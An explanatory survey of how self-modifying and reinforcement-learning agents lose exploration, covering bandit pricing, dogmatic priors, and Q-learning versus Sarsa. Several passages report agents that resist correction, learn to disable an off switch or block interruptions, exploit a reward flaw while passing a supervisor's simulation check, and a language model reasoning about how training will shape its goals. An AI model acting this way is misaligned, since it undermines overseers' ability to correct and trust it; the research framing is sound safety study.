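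Hibbard (2011) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent changes its policy only if the change brings a strict gain, and since no policy can beat an optimal one, it never changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent with the same rule would also never modify itself. Their own theorem holds without this rule, because a realistic agent will replace its policy only with one that does equally well, however it breaks ties.

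Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that the equation holds only with probability 1, not in every possible case. These differ only if the agent assigns some observation probability zero. Both papers define beliefs in a way that rules this out, so the objection matters little within the model.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to histories that the agent's own choices can produce. If an agent will never press a certain button, it loses nothing by adopting a policy that would behave disastrously after the button was pressed. Everitt and colleagues say this should never affect what the agent does. That is true if the agent always follows its policy, but a fault or an unplanned trial could cause the button to be pressed, and the theorem does not cover what happens next.

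The theorem also measures safety by the agent's own beliefs. The realistic formula averages over the observations the agent expects, and the paper measures performance with the same beliefs. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by this measure. If the agent is wrong about the world, it can make a change that looks harmless or beneficial to it but is very harmful.

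Hibbard explains why the agent cannot simply correct this by installing better beliefs. When it looks ahead, it can only judge a new prediction model by the predictions of the old one, and by that standard the old model looks best. Evidence that a different model is more accurate has to come from the agent's past actions and observations, so an agent that no longer tries unfamiliar actions will miss some of it.

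### The warning about exploration

Everitt and colleagues end their results with a list of problems that realistic agents still have. An agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it will prefer to become an agent that no longer learns. The last problem is that even a Bayes-optimal agent may explore too little, depending on the beliefs it starts with. Designers can compensate by adding ε-exploration or Thompson sampling, but then realistic agents "may self-modify into non-exploring agents".

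The paper gives this warning as a remark and does not prove it. Theorem 16 does not cover an agent with an exploration step, because the theorem requires the first policy to be optimal and random trials usually make it suboptimal. The model's policies are also deterministic, so representing ε-exploration would require adding a source of random numbers. The reasoning behind the warning is still easy to check with a small example.

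In this invented example, an agent has a familiar option that always gives a reward of 0.6 and an unfamiliar one that it has never tried. It believes there is a 5% chance that the unfamiliar option always gives 1 and a 95% chance that it always gives 0. A single trial reveals which is true, and afterwards the agent always takes the better option. Until then, it tries the unfamiliar option with probability ε = 0.1 at each step. Exploration here always picks the unfamiliar option, whereas the usual rule would sometimes pick the familiar one by chance. The agent can edit its exploration rule without penalty.

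At γ = 0.9, never exploring is worth 6. Trying the unfamiliar option immediately is worth 10 if the option is good. If it is bad, the agent earns nothing in that step and then returns to the familiar option, for a total value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The expected value of an immediate trial is therefore 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5.4 = 5.63.

Under ε-exploration, the agent makes this trial with probability 0.1. Otherwise it earns 0.6 and faces the same situation one step later. Its value V satisfies

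V = 0.1 × 5.63 + 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.9V),

which gives V = 5.81. This is less than 6, so the agent expects to gain 0.19 by deleting its exploration step. The table also shows what each policy is really worth when the unfamiliar option is good and when it is bad, and repeats the calculation for γ = 0.99.

| | Never explore | ε-exploration | Try once immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, expected value | 6 | 5.81 | 5.63 |
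| γ = 0.9, if the option is good | 6 | 8.11 | 10 |
| γ = 0.9, if the option is bad | 6 | 5.68 | 5.40 |
| γ = 0.99, expected value | 60 | 61.31 | 61.43 |

If the option is good, the agent has given up 8.11 for 6. The familiar option's rewards carry no information about the unfamiliar one, so the agent's belief stays at 5% however long it runs, and it never finds out what it gave up.

This does not show that the agent reasoned badly. If its 5% estimate is accurate, then out of a hundred agents in the same position, about 95 gain 0.32 by deleting exploration and 5 lose 2.11, so deleting it is better on average. But at γ = 0.9, exploring is worthwhile if the option has more than a 13% chance of being good. Suppose the agent estimates 5% when the real chance for options of this kind is 20%. ε-exploration is then worth 6.17 on average, and an agent that deletes it loses 0.17. The agent cannot distinguish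 this case from one in which its estimate is accurate.

At γ = 0.99, later rewards count for much more and the order reverses. Never exploring is worth 60, ε-exploration 61.31, and an immediate trial 61.43. The agent still deletes its exploration step, but replaces it with a single deliberate trial. This is worth 0.12 more than ε-exploration because the agent doesn't wait for a random number to trigger a trial it already considers worthwhile.

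The boundary between the two cases is a discount factor of about 0.965, at which all three policies have the same value. At any other discount factor, the value of ε-exploration lies between those of the other two, because choosing at random between trying now and waiting cannot be better than choosing the better option. In this example, a patient agent and an impatient one therefore both delete the random rule, and the discount factor determines only whether any exploration remains.

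The deletion would also happen quickly. In the model, the best action includes the best choice of next policy. An agent that takes its best action 90% of the time and knows how its exploration rule works would therefore remove the rule on its first step with 90% probability.

An agent may also be less patient than its designers. Suppose the designers use a discount factor of 0.99 but give the agent one of 0.9. The agent then refuses a trial that its designers would value at 1.43 more than never exploring. One reason for such a mismatch, according to Tětek and colleagues, is that optimising the long-term future may be too hard to compute.

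### Agents that are almost optimal

An agent with an exploration step is slightly worse than optimal by its own standards, and Theorem 16 does not apply to it. Tětek and colleagues asked what self-modification can do to agents of this kind. They use the same model but let the agent's choices fall short of the best available value by up to some amount, here called δ. They prove that after t steps of possible self-modification, the agent's expected shortfall from that point on can be as large as

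δ/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The possible loss thus grows exponentially with time.

Discounting makes distant losses look small. A loss of x that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × x at the start, so a policy can be within δ of the best and still lead to large losses later. The proof includes an example with two world actions, worth 1 and 0, and a long chain of policies in which each installs the next. The early policies take the good action, and after a certain point all take the bad one.

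With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the chain can take the good action for 44 steps and the bad one forever after. Discounted to the first step, the later loss is just under 0.1, so the first policy counts as almost optimal. At step 45, however, the loss is 10, which is everything the agent could still have earned.

At γ = 0.9, the exploring agent in the earlier example falls 0.19 short of an agent that never explores. If we treat this as its δ, the bound reaches its maximum of 10 by step 39 and no longer rules out any outcome. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that such an agent need not do this badly. Still, a designer cannot use the theorem about optimal agents to show that an exploring agent will modify itself safely, even if exploring worsens its performance only slightly.

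By contrast, Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly inaccurate beliefs, self-modification does not make its losses grow over time. For instance, if its predicted probabilities for the next observation are never off by more than 0.01, at γ = 0.9 it loses at most about 1.65 out of a possible 10, however often it rewrites itself.

This is reassuring about gradual decline but helps little with lost exploration, because the bound requires the agent's beliefs to be nearly right in every situation, including those it never enters. In the example, the agent gives a 5% chance to something that may be certain. That error is far too large for the bound to be useful, and it never shrinks because the agent no longer tries the unfamiliar option.

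### Why a non-exploring policy is hard to leave

An agent can also end up with a non-exploring policy by chance. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action includes the name of the next policy. If the agent explores by picking a complete action at random, it also picks its next policy at random. The realistic formula cannot prevent this, because the agent does not use it when picking at random.

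In a second invented example, an agent has probability ε = 0.01 at each step of installing a policy chosen uniformly at random. A fifth of the available policies are non-exploring, and the others keep making random draws at the same rate. The agent therefore has a 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 chance per step of installing a non-exploring policy, which takes 1/0.002 = 500 steps on average. Half of all such agents stop exploring within 347 steps, and 98% within 2,000.

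The agent then keeps its non-exploring policy. Installing an exploring policy is itself an action, and a non-exploring agent takes only the actions it considers best, so it would switch only if it ranked an exploring policy above its current one. It may not, as in the previous example, where at γ = 0.9 the agent valued ε-exploration at 5.81 and never exploring at 6. New evidence could change the ranking, but the agent has stopped looking for evidence outside the actions it already prefers.

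An *absorbing* state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Even if such states are rare, an agent that keeps drawing policies at random will eventually enter one. If only one policy in a million were non-exploring, the average wait in the example would rise from 500 steps to 100 million, but the agent would still stop exploring.

A small chance of regaining exploration changes this. Suppose something outside the agent restores an exploring policy with probability 0.002 per step, the same as the chance of losing it. The agent then spends half its time exploring in the long run. If the chance of restoration is only 0.0001 per step, it still explores about 5% of the time.

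The share of one fifth is arbitrary, and for random changes to source code the real share could be much higher. In a discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, an essay on an idealised learning agent that is part of the world it acts on, one commenter considers an agent whose output overwrites its own program. The agent starts without a good model of self-modification, so the commenter expects it to replace itself almost at once with something useless, unless its code is too hard to change by accident before it has learned enough to protect itself. A useless program does not explore, so it counts as an absorbing policy. If designers let an agent choose only among a few policies they have checked, however, the share could be zero.

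An agent may stop exploring even if it makes no random choices and its code has no exploration step to delete. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose code is part of the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. The agent's only goal is to keep its original code, and it receives a utility of 1 for each step in which it does. In their example, one action is harmless, and the other deletes the agent's program for one step before the environment restores it.

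Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the second action again. If that action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would not notice. Ring and Orseau conclude that it falls into a simple kind of behaviour "from which it never escapes", though they argue for this without proving it rigorously. The trial ended exploration permanently, even though it took only one step and did no lasting damage.

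Builders of self-modifying programs have long guarded against such dead ends. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that chooses its instructions at random according to a table of probabilities. One of the instructions changes the table, so the learner can alter how it will learn in future. The designers kept every probability at or above 0.001, so every instruction remained possible, including the one that changes the table.

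Their system also undoes changes that don't raise the learner's long-term rate of reward. This removes many harmful modifications but would not reliably protect exploration. The agent that kept picking an option worth 0.2 on 5% of its steps stood to gain 0.02 per step by deleting its exploration, and that deletion would pass a test based on reward per step. Unlike this test, the minimum probability protects exploration even when exploring lowers the learner's reward.

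Some recent systems prevent the agent from changing how exploration works. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), coding agents rewrite their own code to produce new versions. A separate procedure, which the agents cannot modify, adds these versions to an archive only if they run and can still edit code. It then picks the agents that will make the next round of changes, giving every agent in the archive some chance of selection. If one version reaches a dead end, the search can continue from any of the others.

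*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that agents can also rewrite the process by which they improve themselves. Its main experiments still use a fixed, handwritten rule for choosing which agents to develop further, to isolate the effects of the other changes. The paper reports only preliminary results on letting the system improve this rule too. The main experiments therefore cannot show whether a system with full access to its own exploration rule would keep it, and theorists still disagree about whether it would.

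## Learning rules that count, or ignore, the effects of their own exploration

The agents in the previous section knew which policy each action would install. Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't, and must discover what an action does by taking it. Whether they learn that an action has changed how much they explore depends on which later action the learning rule uses to evaluate the current one.

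### Walking beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) illustrates this detail with an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. The start and goal are in the bottom corners, and the cells between them are the cliff. Each move earns −1, so the agent should finish in as few moves as possible. Stepping into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent uses ε-exploration with ε = 0.1. The code for this example in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses a grid 4 cells high and 12 wide.

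On a grid of that size, the shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. A route along the top row takes 17. The edge route is best for an agent that never moves at random. This agent moves at random on one step in ten, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling on each move it makes beside the cliff. The short route has 11 such moves, so the chance of completing it without a fall is 0.975^11, or about 76%. The agent falls 0.32 times on average before it reaches the goal, and therefore loses at least 13 + 32 = 45 points per crossing. On the top route, only the first move starts beside the cliff, and the agent loses about 20 points.

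Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms on this task. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, the algorithm adds the reward r to an estimate for the next state s′, and shifts the old estimate towards this sum by a fraction α. *Sarsa*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the rule

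Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. *Q-learning* uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of actions given how the agent actually behaves, including its random moves. Q-learning, which is *off-policy*, learns what actions would be worth if the agent behaved optimally from then on.

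Suppose the next cell lies beside the cliff, ten moves from the goal. Moving right from there is worth −10, moving up or left −12, and stepping over the edge −113, because the agent loses 100 and starts again 13 moves from the goal. Q-learning always uses −10. Sarsa uses −113 on 2.5% of visits, which lowers its average to about −12.7. Every cell along the edge has a similar penalty. These penalties add up as Sarsa passes them back towards the start, and they soon outweigh the four extra moves of the top route.

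Sarsa therefore learns a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which would be best for an agent that never made random moves. It earns less than Sarsa during training because its random moves sometimes take it over the edge. If the designers gradually reduce ε to zero, both algorithms eventually learn the shortest path.

### A drink that raises the exploration rate

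In the whisky test by Leike and colleagues, unlike in the cliff example, the agent's actions can change its exploration rate. If the agent moves onto the cell with the flask, it drinks the whisky and its exploration rate rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the episode ends after 100 steps if the agent hasn't reached the gold. The agent does best to walk around the flask.

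Suppose the gold is four cells beyond the flask and only movement towards it or away from it matters. A sober agent advances 0.8 cells per step on average and needs about 5 steps to reach the gold. After drinking the whisky, it advances 0.1 cells per step and needs about 40. The extra 35 steps lower its score by 35 points, seven times what it gained by drinking, and sometimes the episode ends before it finds the gold.

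Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. One version used the Q-learning update and the other used the Sarsa update. They trained each version for a million steps in 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the difference came from the update rule, which doesn't depend on network size.

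During training, the Q-learning agent may drink many times and wander for dozens of steps, but this does not lower its estimate for drinking. When a random move takes it away from the gold, it learns that the move was bad. Its estimate for moving towards the gold remains high, and Q-learning uses only the highest estimate to update the estimate for the previous step. The agent correctly learns that it should go straight to the gold when drunk, but it then values the drink as if it would do so.

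Rainbow normally adds up the actual rewards from several steps before using an estimate, and Leike and colleagues had to switch this feature off to get this result. With three steps in the sum, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the sum reflected the reward lost through some of its random moves.

An off-policy agent can also come to depend on its own randomness. In another test by Leike and colleagues, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other one. The Q-learning agent learned to keep walking into a wall until a random move carried it towards one of the boxes, which made its choice hard to predict. This worked reasonably well at first, but poorly once the training schedule had cut the agent's exploration rate to 0.01.

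### Why ignoring interruptions can be useful

The property that leads Q-learning to drink the whisky is useful when people need to interrupt an agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so the robot gets no reward. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, carrying boxes appears to be worth only 0.5, and it learns to stay inside. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

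Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. In their counterexample for Sarsa, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state where it can earn 1 per step but where an interruption may force it to take an action worth 0. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa's value estimates include the effect of interruptions, so it learns to stay, even though moving would be worth more without them.

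A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the altered rule draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses the estimate for that action, not for the one the person forced on the agent. Both proofs also require interruptions to leave the agent enough freedom to explore, because if a person always stops it in some state, it may never learn what its other actions there would do. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption approach 1 slowly while the exploration rate falls to zero.

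Leike and colleagues also tested this, using a corridor in which an interruption stops the agent half of the time. The agent can prevent interruptions by pressing a button, but this requires a detour. Rainbow with the Q-learning update ignored the button, while A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press it.

### What really separates the algorithms

Leike and colleagues explained the whisky result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this is not the distinction that matters. The paper studies every case in which the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy chose, whether because of an interruption, a damaged motor or whisky. In such cases, the a′ in Sarsa's rule could be either the action the policy would choose, which gives an algorithm called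 Virtual Sarsa, or the action that actually occurs, which gives Empirical Sarsa. Both are on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

They also tested an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and favours those that collect more reward, without estimating the value of single actions. To make learning easier, they shrank the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the gold. The table shows what each algorithm had learned after 100 million steps.

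| Algorithm | What it uses to judge later steps | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from its own policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that really occurs | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of the whole policy | No | Yes |

None of the four algorithms behaves as its designers would want in both tests. But Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes choose how an algorithm treats a change. If they record the move the agent chose after drinking, and treat the random move that followed as something the environment did, Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. It can still ignore interruptions if they record those in the usual way. This approach requires designers to know about the change in advance, and it works only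 if the change depends on the action chosen at that moment and not on the policy as a whole.

Another of their tests shows why designers might not want an algorithm that counts all the effects of its own exploration. An agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In either place, it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the agent, which loses 3 points.

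Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose reality, try to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, and get caught, averaging −2.6. Empirical Sarsa avoids this by choosing the simulation, where it exploits the flaw and averages 0.6. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. The evolution strategy behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they earn the least, because their attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

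Counting the actions that really occur can also leave an algorithm with no stable policy. In an example from the same paper, an agent can stop with 2 points, stop with −2, or take 1 point and choose again, with γ = 0.9. If its policy is to continue every time, something replaces its choice with stopping at −2. As long as the agent sometimes stops with 2 points, continuing is worth more than stopping, so it should always continue. But if it always continues, continuing is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it should stop.

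### Losing exploration instead of gaining it

When an action makes an agent explore less, the two rules have the opposite effects to those in the whisky test. Suppose the agent beside the cliff has an extra action at the start that takes one move and turns off its exploration for the rest of the episode. After using it, the agent can walk along the edge without slipping and finish in 14 moves in total. With exploration left on, any route away from the edge takes at least 15 moves, and walking along the edge loses at least 45 points.

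Once Sarsa has learned these values, it will turn exploration off because random moves reduce its reward. It avoids the whisky for the same reason. Q-learning values every route as if the agent never made random moves, so it counts 13 moves if it leaves exploration on and 14 if it takes the extra action to turn it off. It therefore leaves exploration on, like the ignorant agent of the previous section, which predicted no benefit from changing its policy.

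On-policy learning can therefore protect an agent from an accident that makes it act at random, but it also gives the agent a reason to delete its own exploration. Off-policy learning removes that reason, but the agent may still lose its exploration by taking an action for some other benefit, just as it drinks the whisky for 5 points.

### Small errors that grow

Under either rule, an agent that still explores is only almost optimal, so the exponential bound that Tětek and colleagues proved for self-modifying agents applies to it. A higher discount factor delays the worst case but does not rule it out. With an initial shortfall of 0.1, the earliest the agent can lose everything is step 45 at γ = 0.9 and about step 690 at γ = 0.99.

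Their bound also applies to the average loss over what the agent might observe, so the loss after a particular observation can be much larger. Suppose that at γ = 0.9 an agent considers a new policy that works well unless the agent makes a certain observation on this step, which has a 1% chance. After that observation, the new policy would never earn reward again. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 may accept the policy.

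An agent that chooses imperfectly can install a successor that chooses worse, and that successor can do the same. An error in the agent's goal does not grow in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it judges every successor by the same nearly correct standard, so at γ = 0.9 it loses at most 0.2 in utility, however often it rewrites itself.

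Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that know how unreliable their own decisions are, since such agents might be more reluctant to modify themselves. But they note that in their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

### Valuing actions by predicting oneself

Sarsa and Q-learning, in the forms above, need a small set of states that the agent can visit repeatedly. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends on-policy valuation to far more general environments. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and weights each one by its probability given the evidence. AIXI then searches all possible courses of action for the best. It is Bayes-optimal, but no computer can run it. Like Q-learning, AIXI values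 an action by assuming that it will act optimally afterwards.

Their agent, Self-AIXI, replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps a probability distribution over the policies it might be following and updates it by observing its own actions. After a history h, it values an action a at

Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π|h) Σ_ν w(ν|h) Q_ν^π(h, a),

where ω(π|h) is the probability that it is following policy π, w(ν|h) is the probability that it is in environment ν, and the last term is the value of the action if both are true. For example, if Self-AIXI thinks there is an 80% chance that it will go straight to the gold after some action, for a value of 45, and a 20% chance that it will wander, for a value of 10, it values the action at 38.

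It then takes the action with the highest value, which is at least as good on average as the behaviour it predicted. This choice becomes part of its history, so it learns to predict its improved behaviour and can then improve on that. Catt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions its expected performance approaches that of AIXI. In their experiments with practical approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

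One condition concerns actions the agent does not take. At any moment there is a gap between the best possible value and the agent's own. The proof requires that, on average, this gap be less than 1/γ times as large after another action as it is on the agent's actual course. At γ = 0.9, the limit is a ratio of 1.11. Suppose a door leads to a room where the agent could do very well but predicts it would act badly. It stays out, so it never practices acting well there, and the gap behind the door remains large. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds except in exotic cases. If it fails, the theorem does not rule out that Self-AIXI keeps habits it never tests.

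Even when the condition holds, Self-AIXI only comes to match an agent that is optimal given its beliefs. Catt and colleagues chose this target over asymptotic optimality partly because Cohen and colleagues had shown that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Changes that happen only once

Sarsa could learn to avoid the whisky because every episode began with a sober agent. The first time the agent drinks, its update combines the reward for drinking with its estimate for the next state, which it has never visited drunk. If all estimates start at zero, this update raises the value of drinking. The agent then lowers its estimates for the drunken states as it wanders, but the one-step rule revises the estimate for drinking only when the agent drinks again. The agent therefore has to drink several times before that estimate reflects the harm.

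If the effect of the whisky were permanent, no later episode would begin sober, and all the agent would learn about drinking while sober is that it brings reward. An agent that replays stored experiences could later correct its estimate of the value of drinking, but too late to prevent the change.

The convergence proofs also rely on repetition. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent can reach every state from every other. Langlois and Everitt require it to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they note that ε-exploration cannot guarantee this when something modifies the agent's actions. A command that permanently turns off exploration can break both assumptions. Self-AIXI could in principle anticipate such a change if one of the policies it considers stops exploring after the command. Its decision would then depend on the probability it assigned to that policy, since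 it would have no experience of the change.

Some language models already reason about how training might change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that training could reinforce its present actions and make similar ones more likely later, and sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model. In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers do not want.

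## When a rational agent stops exploring

An agent that correctly calculates the value of every trial can still permanently abandon the better of two options. Economists found this while studying how a shop should set prices.

### A seller who settles on the wrong price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can only find out how many customers will buy at a price by charging it. Each price is like the arm of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", with unknown odds, so theorists call this kind of choice a *bandit problem*. Rothschild showed that a seller who maximises discounted profit and has a finite set of prices to choose from is not, in general, certain to ever learn the true demand.

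An invented example shows why. A seller with no costs can charge 60 cents, which every customer would pay, or a dollar. The seller thinks there is a 50% chance that 80% of customers would pay a dollar and a 50% chance that only 20% would. The dollar price therefore earns an average of either 80 or 20 cents per customer. The discount factor is 0.9 per customer.

At a dollar, the seller expects 50 cents from the first customer, 10 cents less than the sure price of 60 cents. Trying a dollar is still the better choice, because the best plan that starts with it is worth $6.49 in total, while charging 60 cents forever is worth $6. But if the first customer refuses, the seller's belief that the dollar price is better falls from 50% to 20%. Trying a dollar again is now worth at most $5.86, so the seller charges 60 cents. Every later customer pays that price, so the seller learns nothing about how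 many would have paid a dollar. The belief stays at 20%, and the seller never tries a dollar again.

The best policy in this example is to abandon the dollar price as soon as refusals outnumber purchases. Even if the dollar price is the better one, this happens 25% of the time, and the seller then earns 20 cents less per customer forever. A more patient seller makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the seller keeps the dollar price until refusals outnumber purchases by three, which happens only 1.6% of the time if the dollar price is better. The chance of this mistake is above zero for any discount factor below 1.

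*Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* cites a general version, which Banks and Sundaram proved in 1992. With a constant discount factor, whenever an optimal strategy selects an option, there is a positive probability that it will select that option forever.

McLennan showed in 1984 that an optimal seller who can charge any price in a range, rather than just a few prices, may also fail to learn the demand, because some prices are uninformative. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, illustrate this with two possible demand curves. At a price p, the share of customers who buy is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, half of them buy under both, so a seller who keeps charging 1 never learns which curve is true. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller earns 8% less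 than it could under the first and 6% less under the second.

McLennan proved that for some pairs of demand curves, an optimal seller's prices converge to the uninformative price with positive probability. Harrison and colleagues showed that a seller who avoids such prices learns the true demand curve exponentially fast. But avoiding them can be a mistake if customers know that the seller is learning. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that when a buyer may refuse an offer for strategic reasons, the seller often does best to post a price that reveals nothing.

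### One trial worth making and one too many

In an example by Cohen and colleagues, the agent's evidence is accurate, unlike the seller's unlucky sample, but the world may change after the agent stops looking. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that this second action will always give 0. The other 50% is spread over the possible starting steps, with probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) on step i, which is 25% for step 0, 8.3% for step 1 and 4.2% for step 2.

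The discount factor is 0.9, and values are again discounted averages between 0 and 1. Never trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 0, there is a 25% chance that it pays 1 from then on. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action. The trial is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so an optimal agent must explore early on.

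Now suppose that the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The starting steps after 100 had a total probability of only 1/204 at the outset, so the agent now gives a probability of 102/103 to the hypothesis that the action will never pay. Even if we assume that in every other case the action would pay at once, another trial is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455.

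The expected value of trying the uncertain action is less than the 0.5 the agent gets from the safe one, so the agent never tries it again. Another trial would be worthwhile only if the agent gave it at least a 9% chance of success. The agent learns nothing about the uncertain action by taking the safe one, so its estimate of the chance that the uncertain action will ever give a reward stays below 1%. If that action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 150, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on.

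In practice, the agent would stop much earlier than step 100, because the same calculation rules out any further trial after a failure at step 9 or later. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given their theorem that an agent that must learn everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. This example has no such trap, though, and a failed trial loses the agent only one step's reward. The agent stops because it expects to lose more reward than it would gain from another trial.

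### A prior that no experience can correct

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent's initial beliefs alone can prevent it from ever exploring. They study AIXI, whose initial beliefs give more weight to environments with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language. If the agent only has to predict a sequence, the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

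Their construction begins with any policy π that a computer could follow, such as "stay in this room and do nothing". Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments. They define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then combine the two into new beliefs

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

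where ε is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives every environment some weight, so it is as legitimate a starting point as ξ by the usual definition. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that hell awaits it if it leaves the room.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most 0.09. If it follows π, both environments predict the same rewards, and its value is whatever ξ predicts for π. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice as long as

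V_ξ^π(h) > ε,

where h is the history so far. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.2 in the room will stay there, even if it would receive 1 at every step outside.

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to what the agent observed. ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation while the agent follows π, so their weights stay at 91% and 9%. The agent still learns about its surroundings, and its prediction of its future reward converges to the true value. Only its beliefs about actions it never takes remain wrong.

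The agent may stop following π if it comes to expect a value of ε or less from it, because it then has little to lose by deviating. But the designer of the prior can make ε as small as they like, so the agent can be made to keep following π for almost no reward. Leike and Hutter call such a prior a *dogmatic prior*. In their example, an agent is rewarded for predicting bits, and π gets only every third bit right. The agent earns 1/3 per step by following π, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random. The threat of hell would not keep the agent on π if it cared only about its next reward.

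*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the result that does not depend on a single elaborate environment. Every ordinary environment has a twin that behaves the same while the agent follows π but punishes any departure from it, and the prior gives each twin much more weight than the original.

Leike and Hutter do mention a class of environments in which a Bayes-optimal agent always approaches the best possible performance. The environments must be ergodic, with states the agent can fully observe, and the agent must look further and further ahead over time. Such environments contain no hell, and the reward lost to a trial eventually becomes small compared with the future reward it could improve. The seller faced no hell either, but its discount factor was constant, so the loss from a trial never shrank relative to the future reward at stake.

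### How likely are false traps?

The theorem shows that dogmatic priors exist, but a sensible designer would not deliberately choose one. *Musings on Exploration* accepts the result and argues that false traps, which are harmless actions that the agent believes to be ruinous, will rarely be a problem in practice. A false trap causes lasting trouble only if the agent cannot find out that the action is harmless without trying it. Most false beliefs about danger have other consequences that the agent can check.

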